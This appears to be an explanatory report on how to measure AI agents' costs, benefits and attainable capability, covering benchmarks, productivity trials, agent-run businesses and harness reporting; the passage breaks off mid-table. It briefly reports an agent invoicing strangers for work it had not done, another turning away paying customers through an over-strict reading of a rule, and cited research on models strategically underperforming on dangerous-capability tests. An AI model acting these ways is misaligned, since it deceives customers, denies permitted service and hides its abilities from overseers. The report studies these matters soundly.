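The success rate an agent needs depends mostly on how long its work takes to check compared with how long a person would take to do it. GDPval's tasks take an expert about 7 hours on average, and its graders spent over an hour on each comparison. If a review takes one hour, it costs a seventh as much as the expert's own work, so an agent that succeeds a little more than 14% of the time could pay for itself. For the office proposals, the agent must succeed 57% of the time because checking a proposal takes half as long as making one. An agent that scores 30% on a benchmark could therefore be well worth using at one firm but not at another.

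The hour is only a rough estimate of review time. GDPval's graders compared at least two pieces of work and wrote detailed reasons, which takes longer than approving a single piece. But someone accountable for mistakes may read more carefully than a grader does.

GDPval's analysis may understate the savings in other ways. A model's result can be worse than a professional's and still be good enough to use, and an expert who takes over may be able to keep part of a failed draft. But a firm has to pay somebody to gather the information that GDPval supplies in the prompt, and Patwardhan and colleagues report that models do worse when the prompt has less context. They couldn't get cost estimates for Claude, Gemini and Grok, so the analysis doesn't show whether using those models would save money.

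### When to stop spending on the agent

A single success rate hides the fact that an agent often does better with a larger budget. In a review of ways to measure agents, METR draws two curves, one for the agent and one for a person, showing the score that each reaches for a given amount of money. Call them s_A(x) and s_H(x), where x is the spending. The saving from using the agent is

Δx = max over x of [ s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) − x ]

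The term s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) is the cost of having a person reach the score that the agent reaches for x dollars. Subtracting x gives the saving at that budget, and the formula uses the budget where the saving is largest.

Suppose the firm wants a better layout for its warehouse and scores each plan out of 100. A consultant costs $2 for every point.

| Spent on the agent | Agent's score | Consultant's cost for that score | Saving |
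|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 30 | $60 | $55 |
| $20 | 50 | $100 | $80 |
| $60 | 60 | $120 | $60 |
| $140 | 65 | $130 | −$10 |

Of these budgets, $20 is best. The next ten points would cost $40 with the agent but $20 with the consultant, so the firm should use the consultant for them, provided that a person can continue from the agent's plan. METR thinks that on most tasks today, agents do better than people when spending is low and worse when it is high.

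This measure values the agent's work at what a person would charge for it, which may be more than anybody would pay. If a plan that scores 50 is no better than the current warehouse, the $80 isn't a real gain. The formula also fails when the agent reaches a score that no person could reach at any price. For cases where agents are better value at every budget, METR suggests comparing the costs of reaching a fixed score. Here, 50 points would cost $100 with a person and $20 with the agent.

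METR adds that an increase in reliability from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than one from 40% to 45%. In the case of the office proposals, a good proposal costs $34 / 0.95, or about $36, at 95% success. If the firm knew that the agent was always right, it could stop checking and pay $4 per proposal.

### Patches that passed the tests

All of these formulas depend on a success rate, and benchmarks may measure the wrong one. SWE-bench Verified counts a software repair as successful if it passes automated tests, but a repair to an open-source project is useful only if the maintainers, who look after the code, agree to merge it.

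METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 repairs by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The repairs covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had merged years before, and they didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each repair. They accepted only 68% of the human repairs. This rate is a useful measure of how much maintainers' decisions vary, because the projects had already accepted all 47.

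METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model whose work was accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, scores based on the maintainers' decisions were 24 points lower than those based on the tests. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the repairs that passed the tests.

The 68% is based on only 47 human repairs, so it is uncertain by about seven points either way, which METR's margins of error don't include. If the true figure were as low as 55%, the adjusted gap would shrink but still be more than 15 points, so the finding would still hold. METR is less confident that the maintainers' scores rose more slowly over time than the test scores. That trend became much weaker when METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release.

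Maintainers rejected some repairs because they didn't fix the fault or broke something else, even though they had passed the tests. They rejected others that worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. A programmer can tidy a working repair in a few minutes, but a repair that breaks other code may cost a firm more than it saves. Test scores exaggerate an agent's value, but a merge rate can understate it because it counts both kinds of rejected repair as zero.

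The agents also had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems and doesn't present the gap as a limit on what the models can do. However, METR told maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents.

Tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR looked for this problem and found it in only one of 27 tasks. The benchmark those tasks came from had already been screened for unfair tests, so other benchmarks may have more of them.

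### Slower with AI, then perhaps faster

The best way to find out whether a tool saves time is to decide at random when people can use it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of this kind, run in early 2025 with 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, most of which took a couple of hours. For nearly every task, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mainly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they were free not to use AI at all.

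The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut their time by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted a cut of nearly 40%.

At the time, leading models could solve 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own, but they did not help with these projects, which were large and mature, averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and had high standards. The programmers also knew the projects extremely well. In terms of the office proposals, checking took a lot of time and the expert was quick. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other programmers or later models.

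The study's measurements were more reliable than a survey would have been, because these programmers would have confidently given a firm the wrong answer about whether AI was worth its cost.

METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025, but it worked less well because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. The 10 programmers who returned from the first study took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more (METR, 2026). The 47 new participants took an estimated 4% less time, and that interval also included no effect.

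The true time saving was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Some people refused to take part, although the cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may partly explain this. Participants who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long any one task took. METR considers the results only very weak evidence of how much AI helped.

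Counting output avoids some of these problems, but it doesn't show whether the output is as valuable as before. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, starts from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculates that if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. The factor is well below eight because writing code is only part of research. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion, and that is a large assumption about the value of a line, given how many repairs the maintainers rejected for poor quality.

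Epoch AI reports from its polling that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task. A pass rate for complete tasks can't measure the value of that help. An agent might fail every office proposal and still save the designer 20 minutes on each by drawing the floor plan. Epoch AI would expect more disruption to jobs if people started handing over whole tasks.

### From a saving to a profit

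The savings on individual tasks also have to cover the cost of changing how the firm works. If connecting the agent to the price list, the drawing program and the approval queue costs $17,500, a firm that saves $17.50 per proposal needs 1,000 proposals to recover that. A firm that makes 300 proposals a year would wait more than three years, and might have to redo some of the integration work when the model changes.

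The saving is also in the designer's time, and the firm still pays the designer's salary, so it gains only if the designer uses that time for other valuable work. Producing twice as many proposals would help if customers were waiting for them, but the extra proposals are worth nothing if the firm already answers every enquiry.

Experiments in which agents run businesses test this last step, because an agent can't make a sale unless somebody wants to buy. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that gives AI agents real businesses to run, published one such test in December 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). Three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The agents had bank accounts, a payment service, web hosting, email and a browser, and could start other agents to help them. They could not send unsolicited messages, had to deliver within 24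 hours, and had to sell something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

The average losses below come from the results for individual businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, also called MMM-Bench.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

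All 15 businesses lost money. Astra came first without selling anything because it spent little. It had calculated that the most profitable strategy was to do nothing. *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (新智元, 2026) reports that Andon Labs attributed this conclusion more to pessimism than to data. Astra also interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Fable made nearly all the sales but spent heavily on advertising. One of its businesses took in $338 for funeral programmes and lost $503, more than any other.

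The agents could build the websites, take payments and place advertisements, but they had trouble getting people to buy. Of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements, 1.7% bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. Fable spent about $1,711 and earned $698. At a 4% rate and the same average price, it would have earned about $1,642 and nearly broken even, if the extra orders had cost nothing to fulfil.

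This test is harsh in some ways, since few new businesses make a profit in 77 hours and Andon Labs didn't test people with the same money and time. It is also lenient, because the losses leave out the cost of running the models, which an earlier experiment suggests could be large. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that seven agents earned nothing in 72 hours and spent about $2,800 on running the models, compared with $360 on everything else. That is about $400 per agent, more than the average loss of any model in MMM-Bench. One of the seven agents also billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices, but a firm whose agent did this could face costs that it couldn't have predicted from any benchmark score.

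### The café and the vending machine

Andon Labs has also let an agent manage a café in Stockholm since spring 2026, with human baristas making the coffee. By June the agent had 18,486 of its original 300,000 kronor left, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). Much of the money went on setting up the café, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*, so later figures are more informative. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reports that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days in November, and that on many days the agent's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in. The café also had to pay for wages and coffee beans.

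Some of the agent's mistakes had little to do with how well it could do a single task. It arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the driver had no key and no way to leave the boxes. It also took a booking for 150 people and didn't tell the staff. An agent could pass a test of arranging deliveries and still make the first mistake if the test didn't cover access to the building. Andon Labs changed the model from Gemini to GPT-5.5 during the experiment, so the results can't be attributed to either model alone.

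A simpler business has gone much better. Andon Labs runs a vending machine at Anthropic's office, and its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that after a year he doubted people could do much better than the agent. Earlier, in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), Andon Labs had said that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff. Petersson has an interest in the agents' success, and an office vending machine is an easy case, with regular customers nearby and a small range of goods. Still, the result suggests that an agent can run a business when demand is steady and the work has few surprises.

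Success in a simulation is weaker evidence that a system is worth its cost. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where models run a simulated vending machine for a year, GPT-6 Astra ended with an average of $15,514. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, sold nothing in MMM-Bench, where the customers are real. The simulation lasts much longer than MMM-Bench and has different rules, but it also supplies the customers.

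### Is the firm or the model holding things back?

One explanation for the gap between scores and profits is that firms change slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI will transform the economy and that models will keep improving quickly. But they expect the pace of AI's effects to depend mainly on how quickly people and organisations adapt. They also see a widening gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

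OpenAI's GDPval paper points out that electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because laws, habits and procedures had to change first. If AI spreads the same way, a model that scores ten points higher on a benchmark will do little for a furniture firm whose price list is on paper.

OpenAI's current advice to businesses puts more weight on the AI system. *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), by OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, proposes judging AI by "Useful Intelligence per Dollar". Friar advises firms to add up everything they spend on a kind of task, including staff time, review, retries and rework, and divide by the number of results that meet their standard. She also advises them to record how many results were ready to use, needed correction or had to be taken over by a person. If the cost per good result falls as use grows, the firm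 is getting more for its money. OpenAI expects each new generation of models to lower that cost.

This calculation, which gave $68 and $42.50, is a better guide than the price of a token. *AI token prices fell 98% but enterprise bills tripled* (Stan, 2026) reports the change described in its title. If both figures refer to the same purchases, firms were using about 150 times as many tokens. Counting good results could show whether the extra tokens were useful, which the bills alone can't.

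However, OpenAI doesn't follow its own advice in its main example. It says that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.7% on a test of long programming tasks, compared with 69.9% for Claude Fable 5, at a 36% lower estimated cost. That cost covers only the use of the model. If the office agent became 36% cheaper to run and still succeeded 80% of the time, a good proposal would cost $40.69 instead of $42.50, a saving of about 4%. OpenAI also suggests counting code changes that pass their tests as finished tasks for programmers, which is doubtful because METR's maintainers would have refused about half of those changes.

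The two explanations conflict less than they seem to, because the full cost per good result includes whatever a slow organisation adds to it. They differ on which part of the cost will fall first. Where a program can check the result, better models should bring the cost down quickly. Where a person has to check it, as with the office proposals, $30 of the $34 is human time, so a cheaper model would reduce the total only slightly. A more reliable model would help more, but only once the firm trusted it enough to check less, and how soon that happens depends on the firm as well as the model.

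METR's two trials with programmers can't settle the question. The ten programmers who took part in both went from being slower with AI to probably being faster, but between the trials the models improved, the harnesses changed and the programmers gained months of practice.

### Dividing the value between the model and its tools

If the system does make money, there is often no single answer to how much of it came from the model. Suppose the model and its tools together bring in $100 a day from office proposals. The model can't price anything without the tools, and the tools do nothing without a model, so removing either one loses the full $100. These two losses can't both be shares of the total, because they add up to $200.

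Adding the parts one at a time doesn't show how much each contributes, because the result depends on the order. The firm gains nothing until it has both the model and the tools, so the full $100 seems to come from whichever it bought last. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages each part's contribution over the possible orders and gives each $50. This is a reasonable convention for sharing a bill, but the $50 depends on the choice of convention, so a better experiment on the model could not have discovered it.

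The answer changes again when the firm can buy substitutes. Suppose a rival's model would bring in $90 with the same tools, and other tools would bring in $95 with the same model. Then this model adds $10 compared with the rival model, and these tools add $5 compared with the other tools. Those contributions total $15, and the remaining $85 of the $100 can't be credited specifically to either the model or the tools.

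Erol and colleagues ask how much the cost of a correct answer would rise if a whole family of models didn't exist. They found that small, cheap models mattered most for basic arithmetic, and reasoning models for hard mathematics. These results depend on which other models were available at the time, so a new competitor could reduce a model's contribution even if the model itself didn't change.

The firm can decide without dividing the $100. If it keeps the same tools, it should pay up to $10 a day more for this model than for the rival. If it is considering changing both the model and the tools, it has to test the new pair together, because the rival might bring in more than $90 with tools that suit it better.

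## How should tests estimate the most a model could do?

Forecasters and safety assessors need to estimate the performance a model could attain, unlike a firm choosing an agent or a researcher studying unaided capability. To predict which jobs AI will affect in two years, a forecaster has to consider what today's models could do once people have built good software around them. A safety assessor has to consider what someone with skill, money and patience could get a model to do, including things its developer never tried. A test without tools can greatly underestimate attainable performance, and so can a test with poor tools or a small budget.

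### What a score is a lower bound on

Write s(e) for a model's success rate on a set of tasks under a setup e, meaning one particular choice of prompt, tools, harness and budget. If E is the collection of all the setups that count, attainable performance is

A = max over e in E of s(e)

The score from any one setup, s(e), can't exceed the score from the best setup, A. If a test measures 40%, attainable performance is therefore at least about 40%, but the test sets no upper limit on it.

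Some scores don't support even this conclusion. An agent that finds leaked answers hasn't solved the tasks, and a tester who tries fifty setups and reports the best score has selected partly for luck. E must also exclude tools that pass the work to a human expert.

A customer's setup may be much worse than the tester's, so users may get worse results than the score suggests. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let models submit up to 999 answers to each task and counted the task as solved if any answer was correct. When they counted only the first or last answer, which is closer to ordinary use, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The biggest fall was on medical conversations, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, and a patient who received all the answers would have no marking scheme for choosing among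 them.

The lower bound also applies only to tasks like the ones in the test. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that if designers can specify a task precisely enough to mark it, developers can train a model to do well on it. For example, always guessing raises a model's score on multiple-choice medical questions but makes it worse at supporting doctors' decisions. The paper also explains that testers need many runs to estimate a model's average performance, but only one genuine success to show that it can do something. When testers are looking for the most a model can do, they can also step in if a problem unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a refusal or a crashed server, stops the agent.

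### What people can add after training

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure how far a finished model can improve. Davidson and colleagues surveyed five kinds of "post-training enhancements": tools, prompting methods, harnesses, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning (a short period of extra training). These techniques improve different benchmarks, so they converted each improvement into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with an amount of computing C reaches a certain score with an enhancement, and reaching that score without it would take C′, the gain is C′/C.

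For example, researchers had a model with 6 billion weights write 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem, and fine-tuned a second copy to pick the best. The pair beat a model with 175 billion weights, which had taken about 26 times as much computing to train, so the gain was more than 26. The fine-tuning took about 0.05% as much computing as the original training, although answering each question took about 200 times as much as before. Most enhancements in the survey had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% as much computing as the original training.

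Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it goes beyond elicitation. A safety assessor still has to consider it if outsiders will be able to fine-tune the model.

Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate. They ran no experiments and generally relied on one paper for each technique, whose authors had reason to choose benchmarks that favored the technique. A huge gain can also mean that extra training barely improves scores on a particular benchmark. They calculated a gain of 1.2 million on one mathematics test, but considered it implausible. The measure fails when no model can do the task without the enhancement. This is true of most agent tasks, where forecasters would now most like to use the measure.

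Later research gives more reasons not to apply the 2023 numbers to current models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a study of training methods, treats the gain as depending on the amount of computing, because some improvements help large models more than small ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training enhancements make models about three times as efficient each year, but it notes that nearly all the enhancements researchers had studied dated from 2022 and 2023. Developers have since trained some of those techniques, including step-by-step reasoning, into their models, so adding them again would probably help much less.

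### How much labour do benchmarks allow?

Many benchmarks allow models much less labour than people would need for the same work, according to *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a METR staff blog post by joelbkr. By the post's standard, the labour is adequate if the AI can keep using tokens until its performance stops improving or, where cost matters, until it has cost more than a person would.

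Their own mistake was about RE-Bench, METR's set of open-ended machine learning engineering tasks. They expected the models of 2024 to stop improving after a modest number of attempts, but the best score kept rising with more attempts. A single long attempt usually levels off, but agents on RE-Bench can see their scores as they work, so a simple harness could run many short attempts and keep the best. This wouldn't work on a task where nobody knows which attempt went well.

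*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is a less clear case. It gave agents ten hours on one graphics processor to train a small "base" model, one that had completed only the first phase of training, for a chosen benchmark. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, produced models that averaged 23.2%, while the official finished versions averaged 51.1%. The METR staff object that developers spent far more on the official versions, whose training takes thousands of processor hours. But developers also have to prepare a model for many uses, while each agent worked on one benchmark at a time. On a test of calling tools, one agent's version of Google's Gemma-3-4B scored 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own finished version.

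The ten-hour limit may not have been the main obstacle. Some agents stopped after two to four hours. Longer runs tended to score higher, though perhaps partly because better agents found more to do. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model, scored 32.9% under the same limit, a gain of almost ten points. Prompting mattered about as much. Before any further training, the base models averaged 7.5% when they had to follow a chat format, usually without examples. They averaged 18.1% when given a few solved examples in a plain format, the same score Gemini 3 Pro achieved by training them.

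In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), agents had to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. On three of the papers, the best of three attempts by machine-learning PhDs averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, and OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. The METR staff point out that people had four times as long as the agents. But Starace and colleagues also ran o1 for 36 hours, and people overtook it after about 24, so more time alone would probably not have raised o1 to the human score.

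*What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) stopped its agents after one hour to save money, because the original PaperBench agents had improved little beyond that point. Newer models might use the extra time much better, as the METR staff expect, but a test that keeps the same limit can't show this.

### Where the curves flatten

McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of larger budgets directly. Most of them are at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The team ran six models from May 2025 to March 2026 in one simple harness, which summarised earlier work when the history grew too long. The budgets below are in tokens, and where the usual budget is a range, the table gives its upper end. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

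| Benchmark | Usual budget | Largest budget | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

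TerminalBench's small gain in points doesn't show that it has almost no room for improvement, because its budget grew by a factor of only 1.4, while HealthBench's grew by more than 600. Extrapolated to a tenfold increase, TerminalBench's gain would be close to FrontierMath's. This estimate is uncertain because it relies on such a small change in budget, but all six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached the limit. FrontierMath's gain is also uncertain, because the study used only 12 of its problems, and 11.7 points is equivalent to between one and two of them.

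The models gained 8.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam from larger budgets, without tools or feedback on whether their answers were right. That is about as much as several models in the earlier comparison gained when their developers added search and code. The scoring rules and models differ, but the result strengthens the suspicion that part of the apparent benefit of tools comes from working longer.

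A model that stops improving with more tokens can sometimes do better if the tokens are used differently. On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. But when McFadyen and colleagues divided the same large budget among ten separate attempts instead of one long one, and counted the best, the share of conversations with a good answer rose from 50% to 78%. The best way to divide a budget also changes over time, so an assessor who reuses the method that worked best last year may underestimate a newer model. Newer models generally gained less from separate attempts, and on FrontierMath the three newest did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

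A score earned with feedback may not be a lower bound on what a model can do for every user. In half of the runs, the software told the model whether each answer was correct. Being able to resubmit raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam by 25.2 points with this feedback and by 9.3 points without it. A programmer with a good set of tests can give an agent this kind of feedback, but somebody asking an unanswered research question can't, so the score with feedback may be higher than anything the model could attain for them.

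The token budget matters to forecasters because it affects how fast models appear to improve, as well as how capable they appear. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures a time horizon like METR's, but for computer-security tasks and at an 80% success rate. For the leading models, this horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the hardest ones first and hides much of newer models' improvement.

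Testers can't simply remove the limit on tokens. AISI explains in an earlier study that testers underestimate the model if the budget is too small, and waste money on tokens that achieve nothing if it is too large. According to METR, a common compromise is to report the score at the point where further spending brings little improvement, but some score curves have no such point. METR also thinks testers should tell an agent its budget in advance, since a worker with a week would plan differently from one with a day.

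### How far behind are published studies?

Forecasters who rely on published research also face the problem that most studies test models weaker than the best available at the time. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) had an AI model examine 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They used Epoch AI's index of capabilities to compare the strongest model in each paper with the strongest one available when that paper's researchers ran their tests. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, which is more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

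The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text reported when testing took place. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed it took place 180 days before publication. The median gap fell to 3.83 points when they assumed a full year instead, and rose to 14.84 when they assumed no delay. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median was 3.52. Researchers who report testing dates may be more careful in other ways too, so the typical paper's gap could well be larger than 3.52 points.

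The index measures only which model the researchers chose, but the setup also matters, and papers report even less about it. Of the papers that tested a model able to use tools, 5.6% reported whether it had access to any. Of those that tested a reasoning model, 21.2% reported whether reasoning was switched on. Yet about half of all abstracts drew a conclusion about AI in general.

The papers' conclusions may still be right. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any tests, so their audit can't show how many failures a newer model with tools would have avoided. They expected papers with negative conclusions to have tested weaker models than papers with positive ones, but found no clear difference. Even so, a paper reporting that "AI" failed at a task is weak evidence about what the best available model could have done.

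### Tools that nobody has built yet

An assessor can use the best tools available, but E grows whenever somebody invents a better one. This can happen quickly, and earlier scores may not predict the gain. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, then 95.4% with the same weights in the harness that had it write each game's rules as a program, helped by some reruns.

Davidson and colleagues propose a "safety buffer", which means taking precautions before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. In 2023, for instance, Anthropic counted a task as passed even if the model succeeded only 10% of the time, and considered a warning threshold met if the model passed half the tasks. It is difficult to decide how large the buffer should be. A 20-point margin would have been far too small for Sol on ARC-AGI-3, but more than enough in METR's comparison of commercial harnesses,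 which found no clear gain. Developers have sometimes avoided giving a number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 25% on this point for saying only that "we incorporate this uncertainty into our assessments".

It would make more sense to set the buffer separately for each kind of task. AISI finds that larger budgets help most when an agent can check its own work, as in programming and mathematics, so those areas need a larger buffer. Assessors can also read the records of failed runs and ask whether a tool could have prevented each failure. If the furniture agent failed because it couldn't open the price list, an assessor can paste in the prices and see whether the quote comes out right. This lets assessors test the effect of a tool before anyone has built it, but only if somebody can already describe the tool. They might not have thought of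 the program-writing harness for ARC-AGI-3, for example.

### What can an assessor responsibly claim?

A genuine success is strong evidence that a model can do a task under the stated conditions, but repeated failures are much weaker evidence that it can't. If an agent fails all 60 attempts at a task, its success rate could still be nearly 5%, because an agent with a 5% rate has about a 1 in 22 chance of failing 60 times in a row. At that rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts and could recognise a success would have a more than 99% chance of getting at least one. The assessor can therefore say that the model probably succeeds less than 5% of the time with these tools and this budget, but not that it is incapable of the task.

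A model may also do worse on a test than it could. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on governing AI that could help attackers, cites research in which models strategically underperformed on tests for dangerous abilities. It argues that developers should publish their results as lower bounds, pay for more thorough elicitation before releasing a model's weights, and let independent testers try methods the developer did not. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can watch for unexpected uses and restrict them, but it loses that control once anyone can download the weights, so it needs stronger evidence before release.

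Even a thorough assessment may not stay valid if an agent learns while people use it. An agent that keeps notes on its mistakes could be considerably better six months after the test, even with the same weights and harness. Epoch AI warns that testing before release can't establish the most such an AI will do. It had models play a long strategy board game repeatedly to look for this kind of learning, and as of August 2026 they had shown little or no improvement from one game to the next.

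That is mildly reassuring, but it covers only one game, and Anthropic's tests with Slay the Spire suggest that stronger models make better use of their notes. Assessors could give an agent a long series of similar tasks, let it keep its notes, and compare its early results with its late ones. If the results are still improving when the series ends, the assessor should test the agent again after release, with the notes it has by then.

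## How should results with and without tools be reported?

A score applies only to the tools, harness and budget that produced it, so readers need to know what those were. Testers choose these conditions, and conditions that suit one reader's question can mislead a reader with a different question.

### Four ways to run the comparison

| Rule | What a reader can infer | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
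| One standard harness for every model | Which model does best in that harness | It may suit some models better and hide what others could do |
| Each provider's own harness | How well each company's product does | Nobody can separate the model from the software |
| Best of several harnesses | A lower bound on attainable performance | Several times as many runs, and the winner is partly lucky |
| Every model in every harness | How much the model, the harness and the pairing each matter | The most runs, and the answer covers only the harnesses tested |

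Gundlach and colleagues choose the harness according to the question. They would test models in one fixed harness, the one people will actually use, to find out how the models will do in typical use. To find the most a system can do, they would try several harnesses and take the best result.

Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*, a newsletter post from December 2025, recommends using a standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent to compare models. It recommends using leading products such as Claude Code to measure the most that current AI can do.

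Relying on one leading product is risky, though. In *Position: Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering*, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues report Claude Opus 4.6's scores in nine harnesses on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The model scored 79.8% in ForgeCode, another company's harness, and 58.0% in Anthropic's own Claude Code, the lowest of the nine. Some of the other companies may have tuned their harnesses to the benchmark. Even so, an assessor who tested only Claude Code could have underestimated the model by more than 20 points, so Gundlach's advice to try several products seems safer.

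Reporting the best score from several harnesses biases the result upward. If five harnesses were equally good and chance moved each score by about 4 points, the highest score would be nearly 5 points too high on average. A tester can avoid this by choosing the harness on half of the tasks and reporting its score on the other half.

The worst mistake is to mix scores obtained under different rules in one table. Zhang and colleagues cite results from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, on which six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in the same standard harness. The highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 55.4% in a different harness, Claude Code. A table that put that score beside the other models' standard scores would show Opus 14.4 points ahead of the lowest-scoring model instead of 4.9.

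### What goes on a Harness Card

Zhang and colleagues want every result on an agent benchmark to come with a "Harness Card", which describes the harness in seven layers. The examples below are from the full harness in their experiment.

| Layer | What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Where the agent runs, which files and networks it can reach, and its time and step limits | Isolated container, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
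| Tool | The tools, their descriptions, and what the model receives when a call fails | Task-relevant tools, short descriptions, structured error messages |
| Context | How much text the model receives, and how the harness orders, shortens, retrieves and stores it | 32,000 tokens, older steps summarised, five relevant ones retrieved |
| Scheduling | When the agent retries, delegates, goes back or stops | Three tries after a failure, return to one of the last three saved states |
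| Observability | Which logs and saved states outsiders could use to audit a failure | Full logs, ten saved states |
| Verification | How the harness checks the model's output | Self-checks, validation of all output, detection of repeated actions |
| Governance | What the agent may do, how the harness protects secrets, and when a person must approve | A list of permitted actions |

A reader with two cards can look for the layer that might explain a difference in scores. If one quoting agent recovers from a misspelled product code and another crashes, the cause is probably in the tool or scheduling layer. The manager's approval before a quote goes out belongs under governance.

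The example falls short of the standard it illustrates because the phrase "task-relevant tools" is too vague to identify any tool, and the paper's longer specification has the same gap. The seven layers also have no entry for reasoning effort, reply length or cost. In Zhang's study, the limit of 4,096 tokens per reply is listed with the model settings, not on the card. On ARC-AGI-3, the effort setting alone changed GPT-6 Astra's score in the standard harness by as much as 45 points, so a card without it would omit one of the most important conditions.

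The entry for model settings should also say how the tester connected to the model. Epoch AI found that some companies that host open models cut off replies early. One host never received the requested effort level, so the model performed the same at all three levels. The developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on one agent benchmark between its own interface and a widely used standard one.

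Gorinova and colleagues ask for less, with a minimum of the model, the harness version, the dataset version and a hash of the environment (a short code that changes if the files do). They also want at least one extra test that changes something other than the model. These details would stop readers from mistaking two setups for the same one, but they wouldn't explain why two harnesses score differently.

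### Two models in two harnesses

To separate the effect of the model from that of the harness, Zhang and colleagues require testers to run at least two models in each of two harnesses on the same tasks. Testers must keep the task order, environment, marking, model settings and stopping rules constant. The harnesses must differ in a way that should affect the work, such as how they shorten the history or recover from errors.

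Here is such a grid for the invented models A and B, with a harness made by B's developer as the second one:

| | Standard harness | B's provider harness | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 82% | 2 |
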